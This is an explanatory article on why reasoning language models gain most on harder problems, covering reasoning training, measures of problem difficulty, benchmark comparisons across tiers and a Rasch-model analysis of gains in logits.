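# Why reasoning models gain most on harder problems, and what results by difficulty show about test-time reasoning

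## What are reasoning models, and how is the difficulty of a problem measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works on the problem, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking about each question. Reasoning models beat ordinary chat models on most tasks that take several steps, often by a small margin on easy problems and a large one on hard problems. Explaining that pattern requires knowing what the extra training changes and how a problem's difficulty is measured.

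### From base model to reasoning model

Both kinds of model start from a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A base model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the usual way to turn it into a standard, instruction-tuned model. First, supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

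Reasoning training changes what earns the reward. Guo and colleagues gave the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A correct final answer earned reward, and so did putting the reasoning between the required tags, but the content of the reasoning earned nothing. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem, giving attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ an "advantage" of

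$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and made attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and the reward is simply 1 or 0. Each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every attempt equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. So this kind of training learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves.

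During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, although the training did not directly reward length. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning readable.

A second method, distillation, takes less compute. It means fine-tuning a model on long chains of thought written by an existing reasoning model. Guo and colleagues made several smaller models this way from R1's output. Researchers call models trained by either method reasoning models.

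### One long attempt or many separate ones

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) divides it into sequential computation, where later steps depend on earlier ones, and parallel computation, where the steps run independently. A long chain of thought is sequential. A crude way to lengthen it is to suppress the marker that ends the thinking and append the word "Wait". Majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one, is parallel. OpenAI used both long chains of thought and majority voting with o1, whose AIME score rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% with a vote among 64.

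Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, also include methods that score unfinished attempts and drop the weak ones early, and they warn against treating all these methods as one "budget". A single chain that starts from a misconception has to correct itself, while a set of separate attempts can include some bad starts as long as there is a way to pick out the good one. How well extra attempts substitute for a longer chain also depends on the task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model without thinking voted over enough attempts to match the token count of a chain of thought on a long step-by-step task, but this recovered only a small part of the gain from chain of thought. Voting has done much better in mathematics.

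The solve rate is the share of a model's attempts at one problem that are correct. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which researchers estimate by averaging over many attempts (Guo and colleagues used 64 per AIME problem). Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the problem's solve rate is *p*, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

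On a test of two problems, model A might always solve the first and never the second, while model B solves each half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem, A stays at 50% and B reaches 99.9%. Pass@k therefore shows which problems a model can solve within k attempts, and it counts a problem as solved even when nobody could tell which attempt was right. Majority voting is stricter, because a correct answer that appears in 10% of attempts loses to a wrong answer that appears in 30%.

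### Three ways to call a problem hard

The oldest way to measure a problem's difficulty is by how hard people find it. MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, has difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Other sets use the share of contestants who solved a problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses time. For most tasks in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempted the task, and the average time of their successful attempts is its difficulty. Human labels exist before any model has tried the problem, and they don't change when models improve.

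The time a task takes a human expert can still be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. The AI agent GPT-5 had an estimated 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take an expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and it reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would be expected to succeed all six times on fewer than 2% of them. Most of these tasks were instead either easy or hopeless for GPT-5, and the time they take a human didn't predict which.

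Generated puzzles let researchers control difficulty more precisely, because they can change a puzzle's size and nothing else. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, takes at least $2^n-1$ moves with *n* discs, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. But size measures the number of steps and is a poor guide to how hard each step is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that results for the same total number of steps differed depending on how much the model had to do in each turn. Counting moves also misses the difficulty of some contest problems, which have a five-line solution that takes hours to find.

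The third measure is how often models solve a problem. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of thousands of models on six benchmarks, which gives every problem a difficulty and every solver an ability on the same scale. Newer models whose answers weren't used in the ratings still did steadily worse from the easiest group of problems to the hardest, so different models tend to find the same problems hard. The ratings don't explain why a problem is hard, though.

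Measuring difficulty by solve rate can also bias a comparison between models. If the standard model's own solve rates are used to grade difficulty, the hardest tier consists of problems it failed, and the other model can only look better there. Some of those failures are also bad luck, since a model with a true solve rate of 30% on a problem will fail four straight attempts 24% of the time. Grading difficulty with a third model, or with a separate batch of attempts, avoids this.

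### How far people and models disagree

Kordi and colleagues found little rank correlation between their model-based measure of difficulty and most human measures. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In MATH, the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08. Most of these human measures are proxies, such as the length of a question or its school grade, so part of the disagreement may arise only because the proxies poorly reflect what people find hard.

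*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that objection by using data from 10,000 human solvers for each of a set of newspaper word puzzles. The correlation between human difficulty and how much the models missed was still only 0.28 to 0.42. On deliberately obscured code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models and no significant correlations for instruction-tuned and coding models. If this difference holds elsewhere, it would complicate comparisons between reasoning models and the others, because human difficulty labels would fit the reasoning models better.

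Some evidence points the other way, but it concerns effort more than errors. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues that used seven types of problem. The longer people took over a problem, the more tokens a reasoning model wrote. The meaning of this match is disputed. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the reasoning budget did not affect the match in two models of one family, and it calls token count a coarse proxy for computation. Either way, a model can write more tokens on the problems that take people longer and still get different problems wrong.

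In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear predictors of problem difficulty to the internal activations of 60 models. The best predictor reached a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human contest results, but only 0.58 with ratings based on other models' success. As one small model was trained with reinforcement learning, the human ratings became easier to predict from its activations and the model-based ratings became harder to predict. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that model-based ratings become outdated as models improve. That seems plausible, but the human ratings were for contest problems and the model-based ratings were for school word problems, so the results can't separate the effect of the rating's source from the effect of the kind of problem.

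The choice of difficulty measure can therefore affect how much the gains from reasoning appear to differ between tiers. If difficulty for humans and difficulty for models correlate at about 0.3, each tier based on human difficulty mixes problems that are easy for a model with problems that are hard for it, which tends to shrink any difference between tiers. Tiers based on the standard model's own failures tend to widen it.

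### Which comparisons isolate reasoning

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, but did not say whether the two shared a base model or were the same size. Any gap between them could therefore come from reasoning training, a better base model, or both. Hariri and colleagues note more generally that two released models may differ at once in training signal, reasoning style, compute budget and the method of combining answers.

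Comparing a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base removes much of the effect of other differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such a pair, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. However, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 was also trained on reasoning distilled from an R1-series model, so the gap between the two probably understates the effect of reasoning training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, provide a better documented pair. They built Think and Instruct versions on one base and released the data and checkpoints for every stage. Their Instruct model also receives some reinforcement learning on checkable answers, along with training that favours short replies, so comparing the two shows the effect of longer reasoning more than the effect of reinforcement learning.

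Hybrid models have a thinking switch, so one set of weights supplies both sides of the comparison, but switching thinking off doesn't fully stop the reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls the off setting "a softened form of thinking". In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 63% with thinking on and 24% with it off. With thinking off it still wrote about 4,060 tokens per problem, against 1,730 for an older standard model of similar size. A second model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off.

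Training can make the leak worse. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied hybrid models given extra training only with thinking off. They measured the average difference in internal activations between the two modes, then cancelled any shift towards the thinking mode that the training had added. This removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain from the training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes a large part of such gains to easier access to behaviour the model already had.

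The most informative results by difficulty come from a control experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained three models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: one on long reasoning, one on direct answers, and a hybrid on a mixture of the two. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH and is much easier than the AIME.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long reasoning only | 86.7 | 33.3 |
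| Direct answers only | 53.1 | 2.3 |
| Hybrid, thinking on | 86.1 | 29.3 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 77.4 | 5.0 |

Turning on thinking in the hybrid model adds about 9 points on MATH500, the easier test, and 24 on the AIME, the harder one. When the two separate models are compared instead, the gains are 34 and 31 points. With thinking off, the hybrid still reasoned at length on MATH500 but hardly at all on the AIME, and this leakage alone made the gain look larger on hard problems. Although this is one small model and the AIME set has only 30 problems, the result is a reason for some suspicion of difficulty patterns based only on a thinking switch.

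### Search and knowledge

If a clean comparison shows a gain, it could come from better search, which means trying, checking and abandoning approaches until one works. It could also come from knowledge, which means facts, theorems and solution methods stored in the weights that the model may or may not recall.

A problem that Guo and colleagues use to illustrate R1's training shows how a search for a solution can fail. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ for *a* > 1. Squaring twice gives a fourth-degree equation in *x*, where a solver can easily get stuck. One way forward is to treat it as an equation in *a*, which is only quadratic. The quadratic formula then gives $a=x^2+x+1$ or $a=x^2-x$. The second option fails when substituted into the original equation, and the first leaves a single solution, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. Every step is school algebra,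 so a model that fails here probably knew the necessary facts but kept working on the equation in *x* or forgot to check the candidates.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search and gives an example of a question that depends on knowledge. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a solver who has never met the term can't derive it, however long the chain of thought, though eliminating some of the four options might help a little. Similarly, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds that switching thinking on can help with such questions but that thinking for longer adds little.

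Training changes which problems a model needs to reason through. A model that has seen the trick of solving for *a* a hundred times doesn't need to search for it. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about school word problems, where a new problem may take real reasoning after three examples but may need only a familiar pattern after ten thousand.

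## How much larger are the gains on harder problems?

The best-known example of this pattern comes from o1's launch. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 12% on the 2024 AIME, an average of 1.8 problems out of 15, while o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Newer models have since replaced both models, so these scores are now mainly a record of what changed in 2024.

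Only the 74% is a fair match for GPT-4o's 12%, because the higher scores also include the benefit of extra attempts. Extra attempts did much less for GPT-4o. An appendix to the announcement gives it 9.3% for one attempt and 13.4% for a vote among 64. (The announcement doesn't explain why its text says 12% and its appendix 9.3%.)

### From contest problems to trivia

OpenAI tested the same two models on easier and less mathematical questions. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The last two rows of the table are SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and MGSM, which has school word problems in several languages. The scores in those rows come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and scores, and the GPT-4o scores are for the August 2024 version.

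| Scores from 2024, one attempt (%) | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 34.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, all | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 |
| – physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 |
| – chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| – biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 |
| SimpleQA | 40.1 | 42.6 | 2.5 |
| MGSM | 90.0 | 89.3 | −0.7 |

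In mathematics, the gain grows with difficulty. Reasoning models gain nothing on school word problems, about 35 points on MATH and 65 on the AIME. This is partly because a model that already scores 90% on an easier test can't gain more than 10 points.

The rest of the table makes clear that a low starting score is not enough to produce a large gain. GPT-4o missed 60% of the SimpleQA questions, a larger share than on MATH or GPQA Diamond, but o1 gained only 2.5 points there. SimpleQA questions ask for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored about 60% in both physics and biology, but o1 gained 33 points in physics and 8 in biology. The biology figure is rough because only about a tenth of the questions are in that subject.

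The MATH figure also depends on the baseline. In *simple-evals*, OpenAI lists GPT-4o at between 68.5% and 76.6% on MATH, depending on the version, and o1 at 96.4% on the 500-problem selection, so the gain is 20 to 28 points instead of 35. OpenAI also warns there that scores are sensitive to how the model is prompted.

The advantage was less consistent outside tests with a right answer. OpenAI showed human raters anonymous responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The raters strongly favoured o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

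### The gain measured in training compute

A 20-point gain on one test may represent much more progress than a 20-point gain on another. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to put such gains on one scale by estimating how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It calls this measure the compute-equivalent gain.

The method starts from the fact that models trained with more compute score higher. Epoch AI took the earlier GPT models, plotted each one's test score against its training compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve *f* to the points. Reading the curve backwards from the reasoning model's score gives the compute that a standard model would need to reach it. Dividing by what the standard model actually used gives the gain:

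$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of reasoning model})}{\text{training compute of standard model}}$$

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The multiple was around 10 on the hardest level of MATH and on a mock version of the AIME, though estimates for different models ranged from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their standard counterparts.

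The estimate is rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which models to pair. For Claude, it assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The estimate also doesn't account for the extra tokens used to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. About half of the Claude gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking.

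On this scale, the link with difficulty is much weaker. The GPT models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, as expected from their percentage scores, but the Claude models gained more on MATH. This hints that some of the pattern comes from measuring gains in percentage points.

Epoch AI also compared pairs of reasoning and standard models across its whole collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models gained essentially nothing on about 10% of the benchmarks and more than 5 points on most of the others. They did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers can train more easily on tasks with checkable answers, but it isn't confident in this, and there are exceptions. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a standard model known for its writing and probably trained on more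 compute.

### Programming contests, tier by tier

Whole tests differ in subject matter as well as difficulty, so comparing them mixes the two. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covers one subject, with 584 problems from top programming contests. The researchers collected the problems during the contests, before anyone could post solutions online, and a team of olympiad medallists labelled each one by type.

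The tiers follow the rating system of Codeforces, a programming contest website, where a problem's rating is that of a contestant who would solve it half the time. Easy problems are rated up to 2,000 and typically take a world-class contestant about 15 minutes. Medium problems, rated from 2,000 to 3,000, require combining two or more known algorithms with some real mathematical reasoning. Hard problems, rated above 3,000, usually depend on a long derivation that isn't obvious, and more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve them.

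| Scores from June 2025, one attempt (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 32.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 16.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 70.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini-high (reasoning) | 83.1 | 53.5 | 0.0 |

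In both matched pairs, the gain is largest in the *easy* tier. DeepSeek-R1 beat the original V3 by 44 points on easy problems, 10 on medium ones and none on hard ones. For Claude, the gains were 20, 0 and 0. This doesn't contradict the AIME result, because V3 failed seven out of eight "easy" problems, which made them about as hard for V3 as the AIME was for GPT-4o. V3 solved essentially none of the medium problems, and R1 solved few.

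With a stronger reasoning model, the gain extends to harder problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 53.5% on medium problems, while no standard model scored above 5.6%. It led the best standard model by about 48 points on medium problems and 51 on easy ones. Those models don't share a base, so some of the lead may not come from reasoning. The choice of baseline matters even within the DeepSeek pair. R1's gain on easy problems falls from 44 points to 24 when measured against the March 2025 version of V3.

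As of June 2025, every model scored zero on the hard tier, so the tier didn't distinguish between them. Even with up to ten attempts per problem, o4-mini still scored zero.

### Problems that turn on one observation

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the problems by what makes them difficult. Solving a knowledge-heavy problem depends mostly on knowing the right technique. One example is finding the fewest bits to flip in a string so that it appears inside a longer one. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform can count the mismatches at every position in one pass. A logic-heavy problem takes a long, careful derivation, such as working out which quantities to track when counting the ways to split an array into groups.

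Observation-heavy problems depend on noticing something. In one, two players take turns repainting coloured cells, and the task is to determine who wins. A solver can compute small cases by brute force and notice that the table of values starts to repeat every 34 entries. The program then takes fewer than twenty lines.

For each problem type, the study compared the contest ratings of DeepSeek V3 and R1, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on. These ratings take problem difficulty into account. Gains in both pairs were largest on combinatorics, classed as logic-heavy, where DeepSeek gained nearly 1,400 points. Gains were also large on knowledge-heavy types. DeepSeek gained about 700 points on segment trees, a standard data structure, and Claude gained about 500 on data structures. Both pairs gained little on greedy, constructive and ad-hoc problems, which are all observation-heavy.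 On game theory, DeepSeek's gain was among its smallest, and Claude did worse with thinking on.

The 1,400-point figure is only a rough estimate, because V3 solved too few difficult problems to measure its rating precisely. On this kind of scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so 1,400 would multiply them by about 3,000. The order of the types is more believable, since the two pairs broadly agree on it.

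People don't find the observation-heavy problems especially hard. The average rating was 1,900 for game theory and 1,708 for greedy problems, compared with 2,423 for combinatorics and 2,629 for segment trees. So reasoning helped most with the types people find harder, and least with types that are easier on average but need an idea that routine methods won't produce.

Extra attempts seem to help on different types of problems than extra thinking does. When o4-mini at its medium setting had ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose from 1,793 to 2,334, and three of the five problem types that improved most were observation-heavy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a solver can often guess the key claim in such problems, so more attempts allow more guesses. The errors of another reasoning model, o3-mini, are consistent with this explanation. Across 125 problems, its failed submissions contained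 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic than those of human contestants with similar ratings, but 25 fewer errors in turning the algorithm into code.

### Riddles and hacking challenges

*Reasoning Model Evaluations*, an online collection of early o1 results, warns that researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect an improvement. Tests that found small gains therefore deserve more weight than their share of the results.

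In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 201 Japanese children's riddles whose answers depend on puns, reading numbers as words, or taking written characters apart. Sixteen standard models averaged 9.4%, close to GPT-4o's starting score on the AIME, and 19 reasoning models averaged 19.3%. On a subset of 120 riddles, the standard models averaged 7.6% and the reasoning models 17.6%, while human volunteers scored 52.9%.

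The two groups weren't matched pairs, and newer models did better in general, so reasoning may account for less than the full 10 points. The gap was small even though the prompt limited every model to writing only the answer, which stopped the standard models from working on the riddle in writing and should have widened the gap. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was an exception and scored within the range of uncertainty around the human average.

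In some failures, the model wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave a wrong one. Mizumoto and colleagues searched the reasoning of four models for such cases and found that they made up 5% of the wrong answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% for Grok 4. A model may pass over the right answer without recognising it because riddles have no test comparable to substituting a solution back into an equation.

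Newer models show something similar on common-sense puzzles. In *BrainBench* (2026), thinking mode added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, which still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Despite its small average gain, GPT-5.4 improved by 20 points or more in a few categories that take several steps of deliberation, and it did worse in others.

Cybersecurity is a less clear-cut case. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which a solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a secret string. It graded difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. With one attempt per task, o1-preview solved 10.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%, a difference of one task. When the researchers broke the tasks into smaller questions, however, o1-preview answered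 46.8% of them and GPT-4o 28.7%.

The set-up may have held it back, because the program that ran the models showed them only their last three steps and stopped them after 15. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the US institute reran the Cybench tasks with ten attempts per task and up to 100 steps per attempt. GPT-4o averaged 21.0%, o1-preview 25.8% and the full o1 34.5%, with standard errors of 6 to 7 points.

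The gains from GPT-4o to o1 came mostly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. GPT-4o already succeeded in at least 70% of its attempts on nine of the eleven tasks that took people 11 minutes or less, and none of the five models tested solved any of the 16 tasks that took people more than 75 minutes. Between these extremes, the success rate rose from 20% with GPT-4o to 100% with o1 on a 20-minute reverse engineering task, and from 0% to 100% on a 42-minute cryptography task. All three tasks that only o1 solved were in cryptography, the category closest to mathematics.

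Zhang and colleagues thought that the models struggled with insights that take experts a long time to reach. Insight doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle, because no model could carry out the length extension attack needed for their hardest task, even when the smaller questions hinted at it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that the version tested also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. On a separate set of software engineering tasks, it succeeded 50% of the time, against 67% for the best of the other models.

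These results are old, and Claude Mythos Preview has since solved all 40 Cybench tasks on the first attempt, according to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026).

### Long chains of familiar steps

Gains are large on problems that are hard because they require many dependent steps, most of which the model can already do individually. Examples include contest algebra, physics calculations, combinatorics and cryptography. Gains are small when the model lacks a necessary fact or the solution requires an idea that the earlier steps don't lead to.

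These categories differ in many other ways, but *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared them more closely within one kind of task. It tested Claude on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where the reader has to keep track of who did what to whom. Some of the sentences were plausible, so that a reader could often guess the right answer from the meaning of the words. Others were implausible, and only the grammar could settle the question. At the sixth level of complexity, thinking added the following:

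| Gain from thinking (points) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible sentences | 13.7 | 40.8 |
| Implausible sentences | 48.9 | 45.2 |

When the sentences were plausible, thinking helped more on harder questions, as it usually does, but it helped about equally on easy and hard questions when the sentences were implausible. The gain depended on whether the model could get the answer without working through the sentence's structure. Easy questions usually allow this, which may be why gains so often increase with difficulty.

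The model also has to handle the kind of steps involved well. In *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, but only 52.8% of a version with obscured wording and 23.6% of larger problems that needed longer plans.

Writing out the steps may matter more than special training to do so. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. The main gains they report are very large, such as from 8.8% to 93.2% for GPT-5.1, because the baseline models answered with almost no working. Scores for the open Qwen3-VL-32B models separate the effect of writing out the steps from that of the training. The standard version scored 6.5% when it answered at once and 54.6%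 when it could write out its working, and the reasoning version scored 61.7%. Nearly seven-eighths of the total gain therefore came without the reasoning version. Across the models, the gain was largest on questions of moderate difficulty and smaller on those that most students got wrong.

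## How much of the pattern comes from measuring in percentage points?

Scores can't exceed 100%, so easy tests leave little room for improvement. A model that improved equally on everything would therefore seem to improve more on harder tests, up to a point. Measuring gains on a scale with no upper or lower limit removes much of this effect, and exam statisticians have used such a scale for decades.

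### Logits and the Rasch model

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at a solve rate of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A solve rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% about +2.2, and 10% about −2.2. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting point.

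The Rasch model, which takes its name from the statistician Georg Rasch, places solvers and problems on this scale. For model *m* and problem *i*,

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \theta_m - b_i$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty solves it half the time. If a new model's ability is 2 higher than an old model's, it gains 2 logits on every problem, easy or hard. In percentage points, that uniform improvement looks like this:

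| Old solve rate | New solve rate | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 12% | 50% | 38 |
| 1% | 7% | 6 |

As the old model's solve rate falls, the gain in points grows until that rate reaches about 27%, then shrinks. Someone who compared only the problems at 90% with those at 12% would miss this and conclude that the new model is mainly better at hard problems. If every problem gains Δ logits, the gain in points is largest where the old model's logit was −Δ/2. This peak is at an old solve rate of 38% for a gain of 1 logit and 18% for a gain of 3, so it moves to harder problems as the uniform gain increases.

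The gains on the Korean entrance exam and the hacking tasks, which were largest at intermediate difficulty, have this humped shape.

The Rasch model allows two language models to differ in only one number. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each problem a discrimination $a_i$ as well:

$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = a_i(\theta_m - b_i)$$

On a problem with high discrimination, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the solve rate. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies both formulas to language models and adds a third, which subtracts a term for the mismatch between a particular model and a particular problem.

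The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are more useful to someone who just wants problems solved. Logits help with the narrower question of whether the gains on hard problems are larger than a single overall improvement would produce.

### o1's launch scores in logits

In the scores OpenAI published when it launched o1, the model beat GPT-4o by 62 points on the AIME, or about 3.0 logits, and by 34.5 points on MATH, or about 2.5 logits. So the AIME gain is 1.8 times the MATH gain in percentage points but only 1.2 times in logits. With other published baselines for GPT-4o, the AIME gain is as high as 3.3 logits and the MATH gain as low as 2.1. The gain on the harder test is therefore still larger, by between 0.5 and 1.2 logits.

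Converting to logits also shrinks the opposite pattern in LiveCodeBench Pro, where the gain is larger on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1 beat the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 by 24 percentage points (1.0 logits) on the easy problems and 4 points (0.6 logits) on the medium ones.

Measuring in logits does much less to shrink the differences between kinds of question. o1's gain was 2.2 logits on graduate-level physics, 0.3 on biology and 0.1 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. It also gained nothing on the school word problems, and a ceiling of 100% isn't enough to explain that. GPT-4o scored 90% there, so a gain of 2.5 logits would have brought o1 to 99%, but it scored 89%. Wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions could be responsible, since they would put the real ceiling below 100%.

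These conversions are rough because a test score is an average, and the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. Take a model that solves half the problems on a test 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for a score of 50%. If it gains 2 logits on every problem, its score rises only to 53.4%, which looks like a gain of 0.14 logits. If it had solved every problem half the time, the same 2-logit gain would have raised its score from 50% to 88%.

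Real tests have this kind of spread. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,408 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 60 recent AIME problems. The model averaged about 18%, but it solved 8 of the problems at least half the time and 22 of them no more than five times in 1,408 attempts. Converting whole-test scores to logits therefore tends to understate how much a model improved on individual problems, and by a different amount for each test. This could easily produce the gap of 0.5 to 1.2 logits between AIME and MATH.

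### One rising ability on METR's tasks

Results for individual problems allow a better test. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to examine whether models released since o1-preview (September 2024) have improved more on hard tasks than their general improvement would predict.

Meng and colleagues began with METR's tasks for AI agents. For each band of task lengths, they measured how fast the success rate rose with a model's release date, before and after September 2024. They then fitted a Rasch model, which gives each AI model a single ability and each task a fixed difficulty, and calculated how fast the success rate in each band should have risen if ability and difficulty alone determined the chance of success.

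| Time the task takes people | Before (points per year) | After | After, Rasch prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Before September 2024, progress was fastest on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes. Afterwards it was fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and progress on the longest tasks went from almost nothing to 21 percentage points a year. The Rasch model also puts the fastest progress in the 15-to-60-minute band, even though it gives newer models no special strength on long tasks. As ability rises, success rates on short tasks get close to 100% and have little room to grow. Success rates on longer tasks move away from zero, where the same gain in logits had added few percentage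 points.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the shift towards longer tasks is mostly an artefact of measurement. They compare it to "emergent abilities", sudden jumps in skill as models grew, which other researchers traced largely to the choice of scoring rule.

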